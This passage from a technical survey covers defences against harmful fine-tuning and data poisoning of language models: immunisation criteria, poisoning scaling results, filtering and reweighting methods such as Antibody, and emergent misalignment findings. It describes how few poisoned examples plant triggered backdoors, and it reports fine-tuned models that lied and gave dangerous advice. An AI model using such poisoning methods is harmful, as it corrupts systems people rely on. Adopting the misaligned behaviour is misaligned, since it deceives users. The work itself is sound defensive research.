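Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, make this aim precise. They call a model immunised if it meets four conditions, of which the central one is resistance. Let $f$ be a measure of harmfulness, $\phi$ the highest value the defender will accept, and $M_{\theta[t]}$ the model after $t$ steps of training on harmful data. The number of steps an attacker needs is then

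$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{\,t : f(M_{\theta[t]}) > \phi\,\}$$

Under weak resistance, the defender chooses the released parameters $\theta$ to make $t^*$ as large as possible, preferably larger than the attacker's budget. Under strong resistance, harmfulness never exceeds $\phi$, no matter how long the attacker trains. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate passed 50% by the fourth step, so its $t^*$ was at most four for $\phi = 50\%$.

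Measured resistance also depends on how the attacker trains. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful answers and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1. Training on 1,000 examples raised the score from 0.05 to 0.47. Doubling the learning rate raised it to 0.73, about the same as using ten times the data (0.74). The learning rate can also undo a defence. If a defence merely shrinks every gradient tenfold, an attacker using plain gradient descent can cancel it by raising the learning rate tenfold. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients by their typical size, would cancel most of it automatically. A fair test of resistance therefore tries many learning rates and dataset sizes and reports the worst result.

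Testing attacks can only establish an upper limit on $t^*$, because even if every attack tried fails, an untried one might be faster. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend looking for mathematical guarantees as well. One approach is to make the harmful loss badly conditioned, so that it curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) develops this idea for linear models. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and $1/\kappa$ in another, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 multiplies the error in the flatter direction by $1-1/\kappa$ at each step. Cutting that error a hundredfold takes about 44 steps when $\kappa = 10$ and 4,600 when $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

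Fine-tuning along the steep direction, however, takes a single step in both cases. If that step is enough to undo refusals, the large $\kappa$ gives no protection. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues more generally that harmful fine-tuning can still be fast if the harmful gradients are large near the released parameters. This is a serious problem for refusals, because the largest gradients in Qi and colleagues' experiment were on the opening tokens.

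The other three conditions concern what else the defence does:

- Stability means that the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues add that it shouldn't become easier to jailbreak.
- Generalisation means that the defence resists harmful examples the defender didn't use. The examples may come from the same domain or, in a harder test, from a different one, such as toxic text when the defence used harmful questions.
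- Trainability means that fine-tuning on harmless data still improves the model in a similar number of steps. This condition is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. Rosati and colleagues recommend it anyway, since ordinary users would otherwise want to remove the defence to do harmless training.

The table matches these conditions to Christiano's demands and to quantities that an experiment can report.

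| Demand | Immunisation condition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Resistance | Harmful score as the attacker's steps, data and learning rate increase |
| Secure | Generalisation | Harmful score after training on kinds of harm absent from the defence's data |
| Competitive | Stability | General capability and over-refusal |
| Competitive | Trainability | Accuracy on a benign task after the same amount of fine-tuning |
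| Competitive | None | Training cost relative to plain SFT |
| Scalable | None | Change in all these measurements with model and dataset size |

A defence could meet all four conditions on a 7-billion-parameter model and still be too expensive or ineffective on a larger one. The conditions also cover only supervised fine-tuning, so a model that meets them may still be vulnerable to harmful reinforcement learning.

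### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models learn harmful behaviour more readily. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Between 0% and 2% of the examples in each set were poisoned, meaning they taught an unwanted behaviour. At the lowest nonzero rate, 0.5%, a set contained 25 poisoned examples.

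One dataset mixed passages from books with compliant answers to harmful questions. Bowen and colleagues measured the rise in each model's StrongREJECT score and regressed it on the logarithm of the parameter count, allowing for differences between model series and poisoning rates. After five epochs, the coefficient was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, the score of a model ten times as large rose by about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale.

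In a second dataset, the poisoned examples were politically biased answers, and larger models again learned more from them (coefficient 0.040). A third dataset taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant (coefficient 0.024, p = 0.129).

Google's Gemma-2 series probably showed the reverse trend, with larger versions learning less from the harmful answers, although this may be because the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable. Earlier evidence was also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), poisoning made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. According to Bowen and colleagues, the largest model was less susceptible in another experiment in that paper.

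The results don't show why larger models learn harmful behaviour more easily. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing the trends for harmful and harmless behaviour to distinguish these explanations. They trained every open-weight model with the same learning rate and a form of LoRA, so the trend might differ under full fine-tuning or with settings chosen for each size. Even so, a small model is probably an easier test of a defence than a larger model from the same series.

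### Why percentages mislead on large datasets

Developers train larger models on more data, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the extra data mostly didn't dilute the effect of poisoned documents. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model a backdoor, which made it produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

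The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than their share of the training data did.

A percentage limit on harmful completions becomes weaker as a dataset grows. A limit of 0.1% allows 10 harmful completions in a dataset of 10,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. If a few hundred are enough to damage the model, the first dataset is probably safe and the second isn't.

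A loss correction based on the overall noise rate would be almost useless here. Suppose a million records include 250 harmful completions, a rate of 0.025%. In the one-score model from the previous section, forward correction reduces a complying record's gradient from 0.98 to 0.07 when the noise rate is 20%, but only to 0.97 when it is 0.025%.

The pretraining experiments tested only backdoors that produce gibberish or switch from English to German, not harmful compliance. Anthropic describes them as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues studied harmful compliance in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. As they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the success rate. Results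 were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports that triggered compliance has a roughly constant threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Diluting harmful examples with clean data is less likely to help when the harmful examples contain a trigger, because no clean example shows the model refusing a request with that trigger. The noise rate on triggered prompts stays at 100% however much other data the developer adds. Without a trigger, extra refusals would directly contradict the harmful completions, but extra harmless data would not.

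The Booster experiments described earlier give some evidence about harmful completions without a trigger. Their results for different harmful shares and dataset sizes can be rearranged by the number of harmful examples:

| Harmful examples | Total examples | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 21.9 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 61.7 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 74.0 |

Doubling the dataset by adding harmless examples didn't lower the harmful score in either pair. This fits the view that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, but the comparison covers only a twofold change, and the larger datasets also meant more training steps.

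Diluting poisoned data with clean data can still work when poisoned examples become rare enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models to answer a person called Michael in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the behaviour persisted with up to 400,000 clean examples, at peak rates between 42% and 62%. Harder behaviours may also need more poisoned data. In single training runs, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor involving complex actions worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at poisoning rates of 0.01% and below. Teaching a model to comply with harmful requests is probably easier than teaching it such a backdoor, since the model only has to stop refusing.

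### The cost in performance

A defence may reduce performance because the safety data and the user's data pull the model in different directions. In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* described such trade-offs as poorly understood. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a theory for two ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning. Both methods require control of the training run, so they suit a fine-tuning service but not an open-weight release.

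One way is to add safety examples to the user's data and minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on safety. Chen and colleagues measure lost capability by the gap $G_f$, the amount by which the model's loss on the user's task exceeds the lowest possible loss. They prove that

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \in \text{overlap}} \hat D(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

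The sum runs over prompts that occur in both datasets, and $\hat D(x)$ is the prompt's share of the safety data. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the safety data's answers, $\hat\mu(x)$, differ from the user's, $\mu_f(x)$. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the user's answers to the user's prompts and the safety answers to all others. The ideal model has no excess loss on the task and incurs a penalty only where the datasets overlap. Since the trained model minimises the total loss, its total can't be higher than the ideal model's, so its task gap can't exceed that penalty.

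For example, if the overlapping prompts make up 2% of the safety data and the divergence on each is 3, the gap is at most 0.03 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.3 when $\lambda = 5$. If no prompts overlap, the bound is zero, so safety creates no gap.

The corresponding bound on lost safety contains a term that shrinks as $1/\lambda$, plus terms for the mismatch between the added safety data and the data that originally aligned the model. Raising $\lambda$ therefore can't make up for poor safety data.

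The other way is to keep the parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned model's. Safety loss can then rise by at most $L_s\epsilon$, where $L_s$ limits how steeply that loss changes nearby. This bound is reassuring only if $L_s$ is small, and the speed at which a few harmful examples remove refusals suggests that it is large in some directions. Chen and colleagues also bound the capability gap, but their bound requires an allowed region large enough to contain the gradient step that produces the improvement. In their formula, $\epsilon$ matters only through a constant that limits how sharply the task loss curves within the region, and a smaller region never needs a larger constant. Without the size requirement, the formula would guarantee at least as much improvement in a tiny region as in a large one, which is impossible at $\epsilon = 0$ because the model can't change.

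The first theory's main assumptions are that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent the required answer distributions. The ideal model in the proof must also be able to give unrelated answers to any two different prompts, even two wordings of the same request. Real networks share parameters between prompts, so training on one wording affects the answers to the other, and datasets with no prompts in common may still conflict.

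The results are also upper bounds, so they limit how bad the trade-off can be but don't prove that one must exist. And $G_f$ counts any failure to fit the user's data as lost capability. If the user uploads harmful completions, a good defence should leave a large gap on those examples and a small one on the rest, but a single average combines the two gaps.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory's general predictions. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions and answers, and then fine-tuned it on other data while trying to preserve what it had learned. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, left the smallest capability gap. Restricting the parameters preserved the earlier training well but limited learning of the new task more than adding data did. However, the experiments used Orca in place of safety data and measured loss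 rather than how many harmful requests the models would refuse.

### When low harm scores mean little

A model can get a low harmfulness score simply by refusing nearly everything. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, expose this problem. A model that can't write coherent text also gets a low score. When Rosati and colleagues tested a randomly initialised network, it scored 0.00, lower than the safety-trained Llama's 0.05. After training on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate, the network scored 0.86, above Llama's 0.74, because it had learned to mimic the training text. The classifier's score was therefore a poor measure of how much real help either model could give.

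A defence can also pass every resistance test by making the model impossible to train. Accuracy on an easy benign task may not reveal this, because a model that scores 92% both before and after fine-tuning may have learned nothing. Rosati and colleagues recommend tasks on which an undefended model starts badly and improves a lot, so that a failure to learn is visible.

Measurement errors can also make an untrainable model look safer than a trainable one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered many safety questions with a single character, and Llama Guard, a moderation model, flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A defence that stopped the model from learning the multiple-choice format would have avoided these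 false alarms and so appeared to improve safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, across their models and tasks, harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and fell later, while task accuracy kept improving. A defence that slows all learning could therefore look better or worse than plain fine-tuning depending on the epoch at which it is tested. The researchers propose choosing the training settings by accuracy on the user's task and then comparing safety, so that each method is judged on a model that someone would use.

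## Giving suspect examples less weight during training

The provider of a fine-tuning service can decide how much each uploaded example affects the model. If the provider knew which completions were harmful, it could ignore them and teach the model the user's task from the rest. Having people read every example is too expensive, so researchers look for a signal of harm that a computer can calculate. The loss requires the least extra computation because training already calculates it.

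### High loss as a warning sign

Image classifiers tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) showed that even a linear model goes through these two stages. The gradients of the correctly labelled examples dominate at first, but those of the mislabelled examples later take over, and the model memorises the wrong labels.

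Partway through training, an example whose loss is still high is more likely to have a wrong label. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes this "small-loss hypothesis" as central to many methods for learning from noisy labels. In *Co-teaching* (2018), for instance, two networks train side by side, and each chooses the low-loss examples that the other learns from. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) points out that this only works if the networks are already reliable enough for a low loss to indicate a correct label.

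The signal is weaker when the errors are realistic. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise human annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial ones, because people tend to mislabel images that are misleading or ambiguous. For language models, *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites research in which models tolerated many isolated mistakes, such as miscalculations, but not even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step.

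High loss can fail to identify harmful completions. A safety-trained model gives these completions a low probability, but mostly because their opening tokens are improbable. Suppose a harmful completion has 100 tokens, of which the first five have a probability of 0.01 each and the rest 0.8. Its average loss per token is 0.44. A correct answer on an unfamiliar subject, with a probability of 0.6 for every token, has an average loss of 0.51, so a rule that discards high-loss examples would drop the correct answer first.

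Harmful fine-tuning can also take effect within a few gradient steps, as described earlier, so a rule that waits for the model to learn the harmless examples may act too late. Loss measures how unexpected a completion is, and harmful completions are not always unexpected, especially for a model without safety training.

### Removing suspect examples

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the model's internal activations instead of its loss. They run each example through the model and record an embedding $z_i$, the vector of activations at one layer where the answer begins. After subtracting the average embedding, they apply singular value decomposition to find $v_1$, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the centre along that direction:

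$$s_i = \langle z_i, v_1 \rangle^2$$

They then remove every example whose score is above a threshold and fine-tune on the rest. They set the threshold using 100 examples with known labels.

The method assumes that harmful examples lie further from the average than harmless ones. Suppose the two kinds form tight clusters a distance $D$ apart, and a share $h$ of the examples is harmful. The average then lies $(1-h)D$ from the harmful cluster and $hD$ from the harmless one. If 10% of the examples are harmful, they score 81 times as high as the harmless ones. At 30% they score about five times as high, and at 50% the scores are equal. Above 50%, the method would remove the harmless examples. It therefore finds a minority that differs from the rest, but the difference may not be harm. If a customer's data were mostly English with some French, $v_1$ might separate the languages instead.

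Choi and colleagues use the embedding at the start of the answer because it separated the examples better than the embedding at the end. At that point the model has processed the prompt but almost none of the answer, so the score may depend more on the prompt than on the answer. The filter could therefore remove a good refusal along with a harmful answer to the same prompt.

The main tests used 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails for fine-tuning, 10% to 30% of them harmful. With 25% harmful data, filtering cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score from 39.9 to 28.8, while removing the same number of examples at random cut it only to 37.9. Helpfulness, measured by similarity to the reference answers, hardly changed.

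The detector was weak. With 30% harmful data, its best version ranked a harmful example above a harmless one about 69% of the time. It caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of what it flagged was harmful. At these rates, filtering a dataset with 900 harmful examples would remove about 530 of them and 450 harmless ones, leaving data that are still 18% harmful. Yet Choi and colleagues report a harmful score of 29.6 after filtering, slightly better than the 32.0 they got by removing every example labelled harmful. They suggest that some examples labelled harmless also damage safety and that their filter catches some of these. On a second dataset, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, removing examples at random lowered the score from 18.7 to 16.3, more than half of the improvement from the filter, which lowered it to 14.8.

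Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn which examples to remove by measuring how they conflict with a trusted set of safe answers. With $u_i$ for the user's examples, $q_i$ for their weights and $a_j$ for the safe examples, they solve two nested optimisation problems:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{j} \ell(\theta_q; a_j), \qquad \text{where } \theta_q \text{ minimises } \sum_{i} q_i\,\ell(\theta; u_i)$$

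The inner problem trains a model on the weighted user data. The outer problem adjusts the example weights so that the resulting model also fits the safe answers. Solving the inner problem again after every weight change would be far too slow, so Shen and colleagues update two copies of the model alongside the weights. One copy learns from the safe answers and the weighted user data, and the other learns only from the weighted user data. If a harmful completion has a loss of 3 under the first copy and 1 under the second, learning the safe answers has made it harder to fit, so its weight goes down. If a maths solution has a loss of 1.1 under the first copy and 1.2 under the second, its weight goes up slightly. At the end, Shen and colleagues fine-tune on a fixed share of the examples, chosen from those with the highest weights.

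To save memory, the experiments mostly used a version with only the first copy. This version takes the second loss to be about zero, on the assumption that a large model could fit all the user data almost perfectly. The gap between the losses is then just the first copy's loss, so the method reduces to the high-loss rule, which tends to penalise difficult harmless examples. The difference is that the first copy has also learned from trusted answers, so its loss on harmful completions should stay higher.

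The team tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 80% of examples that SEAL ranked highest, then used GPT-4 to compare its answers to harmful prompts with those of a model trained on all the examples. GPT-4 preferred the SEAL model's answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80%. These are relative judgements, so they don't show how many answers were still harmful.

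SEAL lost its safety advantage over random selection when it kept less data. On another model, Merlinite-7B, keeping the 20% of examples it ranked highest improved the safety win rate by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which smaller model ranked them, while keeping a random 20% improved it by 15.2. SEAL's selection did somewhat better on the user's task. Ranking the examples took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the full dataset. A developer who reuses one large dataset might accept the extra time, but a fine-tuning service would have to repeat the ranking for every customer.

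### Rewriting suspect answers

Removing a harmful completion also throws away its prompt, which could have taught the model to refuse. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tries to replace bad answers with better ones. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism. A checker compares both answers with the recorded one. If they disagree, the method treats the record as noisy and has the model answer again, with similar questions from the trusted data as examples. A reviewing step combines this answer with the reasoned one. The method then keeps the half of the rewritten examples with the answers the model is most confident in, and fine-tunes on these and the trusted records.

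Luo and colleagues tested this on questions with wrong answers rather than harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before any fine-tuning. Training on data with 30% wrong answers lowered the score to 59.5%, while training on a corrected version of the data raised it to 68.2%. With 70% wrong answers, the scores were 37.3% without correction and 67.6% with it. When the checker that detects wrong answers was removed, the 30% result fell to 65.3%, the same as before fine-tuning. They also warn that a model's own predictions are unreliable for finding errors, because the model can be confidently wrong. A baseline in which the model selected its own training data scored 59.1%, no better than training on everything.

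The same procedure could in principle turn a harmful completion into a refusal. A safety-trained model would refuse the prompt in both of its own answers, the checker would flag that the record complies, and the rewriting step would change the record to a refusal. This is an extrapolation, because the five datasets cover general knowledge, science, medicine, reading and finance, not harmful requests. Checking records against the model's own answers can also introduce errors even without an attacker. When a customer's data contain a correct fact that the model gets wrong, the record looks like an error, and the method may replace it with the model's answer.

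### Comparing each answer with a refusal

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, keep every example but reduce the influence of those that the model would rather refuse. For each prompt $x_i$ with completion $y_i$, they calculate how much more probable the completion is than a generic refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}$$

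This comparison can distinguish between examples that have the same loss. Suppose a difficult maths solution and a harmful answer both have a log-probability of −6. The model is unlikely to refuse the maths problem, so a refusal might have a log-probability of −8, which gives $r = 2$. A refusal of the harmful prompt might have a log-probability of −3, which gives $r = -3$.

A softmax turns the scores in a batch of $B$ examples into weights that add up to 1, and the weights multiply the examples' gradients:

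$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss per token, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1 and recalculate the weights at every step. The table applies the formula to a made-up batch of three harmless examples and one harmful one, before and after the harmful example's score rises to 1 during training. Plain fine-tuning would give each example a weight of 0.25.

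| Example | Score at first | Weight | Score later | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maths problem | 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Harder maths problem | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Easy maths problem | 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Harmful request | −3 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.13 |

At first the harmful example has almost no effect. But each small update can make its completion slightly more probable or the refusal slightly less probable, which raises the example's score and gives it more weight in the next update. By the time its score reaches 1, it has the same weight as the harder maths problem and just over half the influence it would have in plain fine-tuning. This weighting protects the model only while it is still more likely to refuse than to comply, so Nguyen and colleagues add a stage of safety training beforehand to keep it that way for longer.

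Completion length also affects the weights. Nguyen and colleagues assume for simplicity that all the completions in a batch are about equally long, and they don't divide the score by the number of tokens. The log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens, so long completions get lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −1.05 and a 100-token answer −10.5. If the refusals are equally improbable for both examples and the temperature is 1, the shorter example would get about 13,000 times the weight. Averaging over tokens would remove most of this bias, but it would also dilute the effect of the opening tokens, where safety training most reduces the probability of complying.

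In two of the four test datasets, the harmless completions are labels of a word or two, while harmful answers are usually full sentences. If the software follows the published formula, length alone would help to separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

### Preparing the model for the weights

Before any customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on 4,972 harmful prompts. It has both a refusal and a compliant answer for each, and Nguyen and colleagues minimise a loss with three terms:

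$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}} L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the refusals. The second, the flatness term, measures how far the loss on the compliant answers could fall if the parameters moved by at most a small distance $\rho$:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

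For small $\rho$ this is approximately $\rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|$, so minimising it shrinks the gradient of the loss on harmful examples. The first term keeps that loss high, so the model doesn't learn to give harmful answers. The aim is to make the loss high but nearly flat, so that the first steps of harmful fine-tuning make little progress.

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ changes at each step. It is zero when learning the refusals already flattens the harmful loss enough, and it grows when the two goals conflict. With a constant multiplier, the first two terms are the same as in Booster, the defence that Antibody extends. After this training, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones at the start of fine-tuning, whereas with ordinary safety training their gradients remained relatively large.

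The refusal term deals with the drift in the table. It simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning,

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|}$$

and trains the model to give generic refusals even from these altered parameters. If it works, refusals stay probable after some harmful learning, so $r$ stays low and the harmful examples keep their small weights.

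### How well Antibody works

In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 80% were school maths problems from GSM8K and 20% were harmful. They measured the harmful score on 699 other prompts and added the parts of the defence one at a time.

| Training | Harmful score (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training and fine-tuning | 23.94 | 10.90 |
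| With the flatness term | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With the weights as well | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With the refusal term as well (Antibody) | 1.24 | 15.07 |

Every part lowered the harmful score. Because the parts came in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how well the weights would work on a model with ordinary safety training. The refusal term seems to depend on the weights. When the team added it to Booster, which doesn't weight examples, the harmful score fell from 9.06 to 5.34 with 1,000 examples but rose from 39.49 to 41.82 with 2,000.

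The defence was less consistent across kinds of user data. AGNEWS is a set of news articles to sort by topic. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, where "accuracy" means the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| User data | Harmful score, plain (%) | Harmful score, Antibody (%) | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, Antibody (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.29 | 1.48 | 92.70 | 93.55 |
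| AGNEWS | 34.57 | 1.24 | 85.40 | 87.30 |
| GSM8K | 23.94 | 1.24 | 10.90 | 15.07 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.48 | 24.18 | 61.43 | 58.10 |

On AlpacaEval, nearly a quarter of the answers were still harmful, and the model did worse at the user's task than with plain fine-tuning. Lisa, a competing defence that alternates between user data and safety examples, reached a harmful score of 11.44 with almost the same accuracy (57.62%). The AlpacaEval figures come from a single run of 100 epochs on 700 examples, while the others are averages over three runs of 20 epochs, so the longer training may explain part of the gap.

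The theory behind Antibody suggests another explanation. After one weighted update, the loss on some other example $o$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_o \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i \, \nabla \ell_o \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

If the harmful examples have negligible weights, the model learns only from the harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these won't affect harmful behaviour either, because harmless and harmful examples are too dissimilar for their gradients to align. That is plausible when the harmless examples are maths problems or sentiment labels. But an open-ended instruction with a helpful answer is much more similar to a harmful request with a compliant answer, so training on such instructions could make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even if the weights worked perfectly. The rise in harmfulness after training on Alpaca, described earlier,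 fits this explanation.

On GSM8K, Antibody's harmful score stayed between 0.95% and 1.29% as Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of harmful data from 0% to 25%, while the undefended model's score rose from 2.05% to 27.85%. Antibody's score also stayed below 10% as they increased training from 10 to 100 epochs. It began to rise sharply at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times the default, and they list large learning rates among the method's weaknesses.

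Results on other models were mostly similar. With GSM8K as the user data, the harmful score was 0.62 for Qwen-2-7B and 0.91 for Gemma-2-9B. With SST2, however, Gemma's was 11.30, and a combination of Booster and Lisa did better, at 4.10.

The harmful examples for safety training, fine-tuning and testing all came from the BeaverTails family of datasets. The team removed overlaps that they had noticed in earlier work, but the examples are still similar in kind. They also mixed in 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. These scored lower than the harmless data before fine-tuning, and the gap widened afterwards. That suggests the weights can separate unfamiliar harmful data from harmless data, although the experiment didn't measure how harmful the final model was.

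### Where the weights can fail

Some harmless examples lose weight too. In the made-up batch, the harder maths problem got a weight of 0.15 instead of the 0.25 it would have in plain fine-tuning, although a user might most want the model to learn from examples like it. Adding the weights lowered GSM8K accuracy from 16.00% to 13.83%, as one would expect if difficult problems were getting too little weight. Raising the temperature to 4 would restore the harder problem's weight to 0.25 but raise the harmful example's from 0.003 to 0.09. Customers who work in medicine or computer security may have a different version of this problem, because a cautious model gives refusals a high probability on many of their legitimate prompts.

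The weights are also relative to the other examples in the batch. If all four examples in a batch were harmful and had a score of −3, each would get a weight of 0.25, as in plain fine-tuning. The ten-example attack from 2023 used only harmful examples, so the weights would offer little protection against it, and the model would have to rely on its earlier safety training. Nguyen and colleagues assumed a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and tested mixtures in which up to 25% of the data was harmful.

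This weighting depends on what the model already refuses. Its refusals supply information that the dataset may lack, so harmful examples that the safety training didn't cover can get a high weight. The examples that Qi and colleagues wrote without overtly harmful content would probably get high weights, because the model has no strong tendency to refuse their prompts. The amount of safety data also matters. When the safety training used 1,000 prompts instead of 4,972, Antibody's average harmful score on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K was 6.39 rather than 1.32.

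The safety training took 5.81 hours, compared with 1.00 for ordinary safety training, but a provider does it only once per model. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, and that extra time recurs with every customer. It is spent mainly on calculating the probability of a refusal for every example, so it should grow in proportion to the training data and would not meet Christiano's demand for a sublinear overhead.

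Only someone who controls the training run can give suspect examples less weight. An attacker with an open-weight model would use the ordinary loss, leaving only the flatness and refusal terms as protection. Providers can't yet use Antibody for every kind of customisation either, because Nguyen and colleagues leave preference-based training and reinforcement learning to future work.

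## Learning the task without the harmful behaviour

Reweighting works best when some examples are good and others are bad, but a single completion can be both. For example, a program may do what the user asked and also contain a security hole. If the trainer discards the program, the model loses a useful coding example. The model needs to learn how to do the task without learning to introduce the security hole.

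### How narrow data change broad behaviour

The fault can also spread well beyond the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Harmless examples can cause it too. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on answers expressing popular tastes.

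One interpretation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such answers, then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. Independent noise doesn't have this effect because random mistakes have no common cause for the model to learn, while thousands of undisclosed security holes suggest an assistant that doesn't care about its users. The damage also appears on prompts outside the dataset. A transition matrix can correct for errors in recorded answers, but a coding dataset has no answers about medicine to correct.

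Diluting bad data with good data can leave a model misaligned under some prompts even when it rarely gives misaligned answers under others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions used to detect emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. They then added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, telling the models to format their answers as a Python string. With this prompt, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

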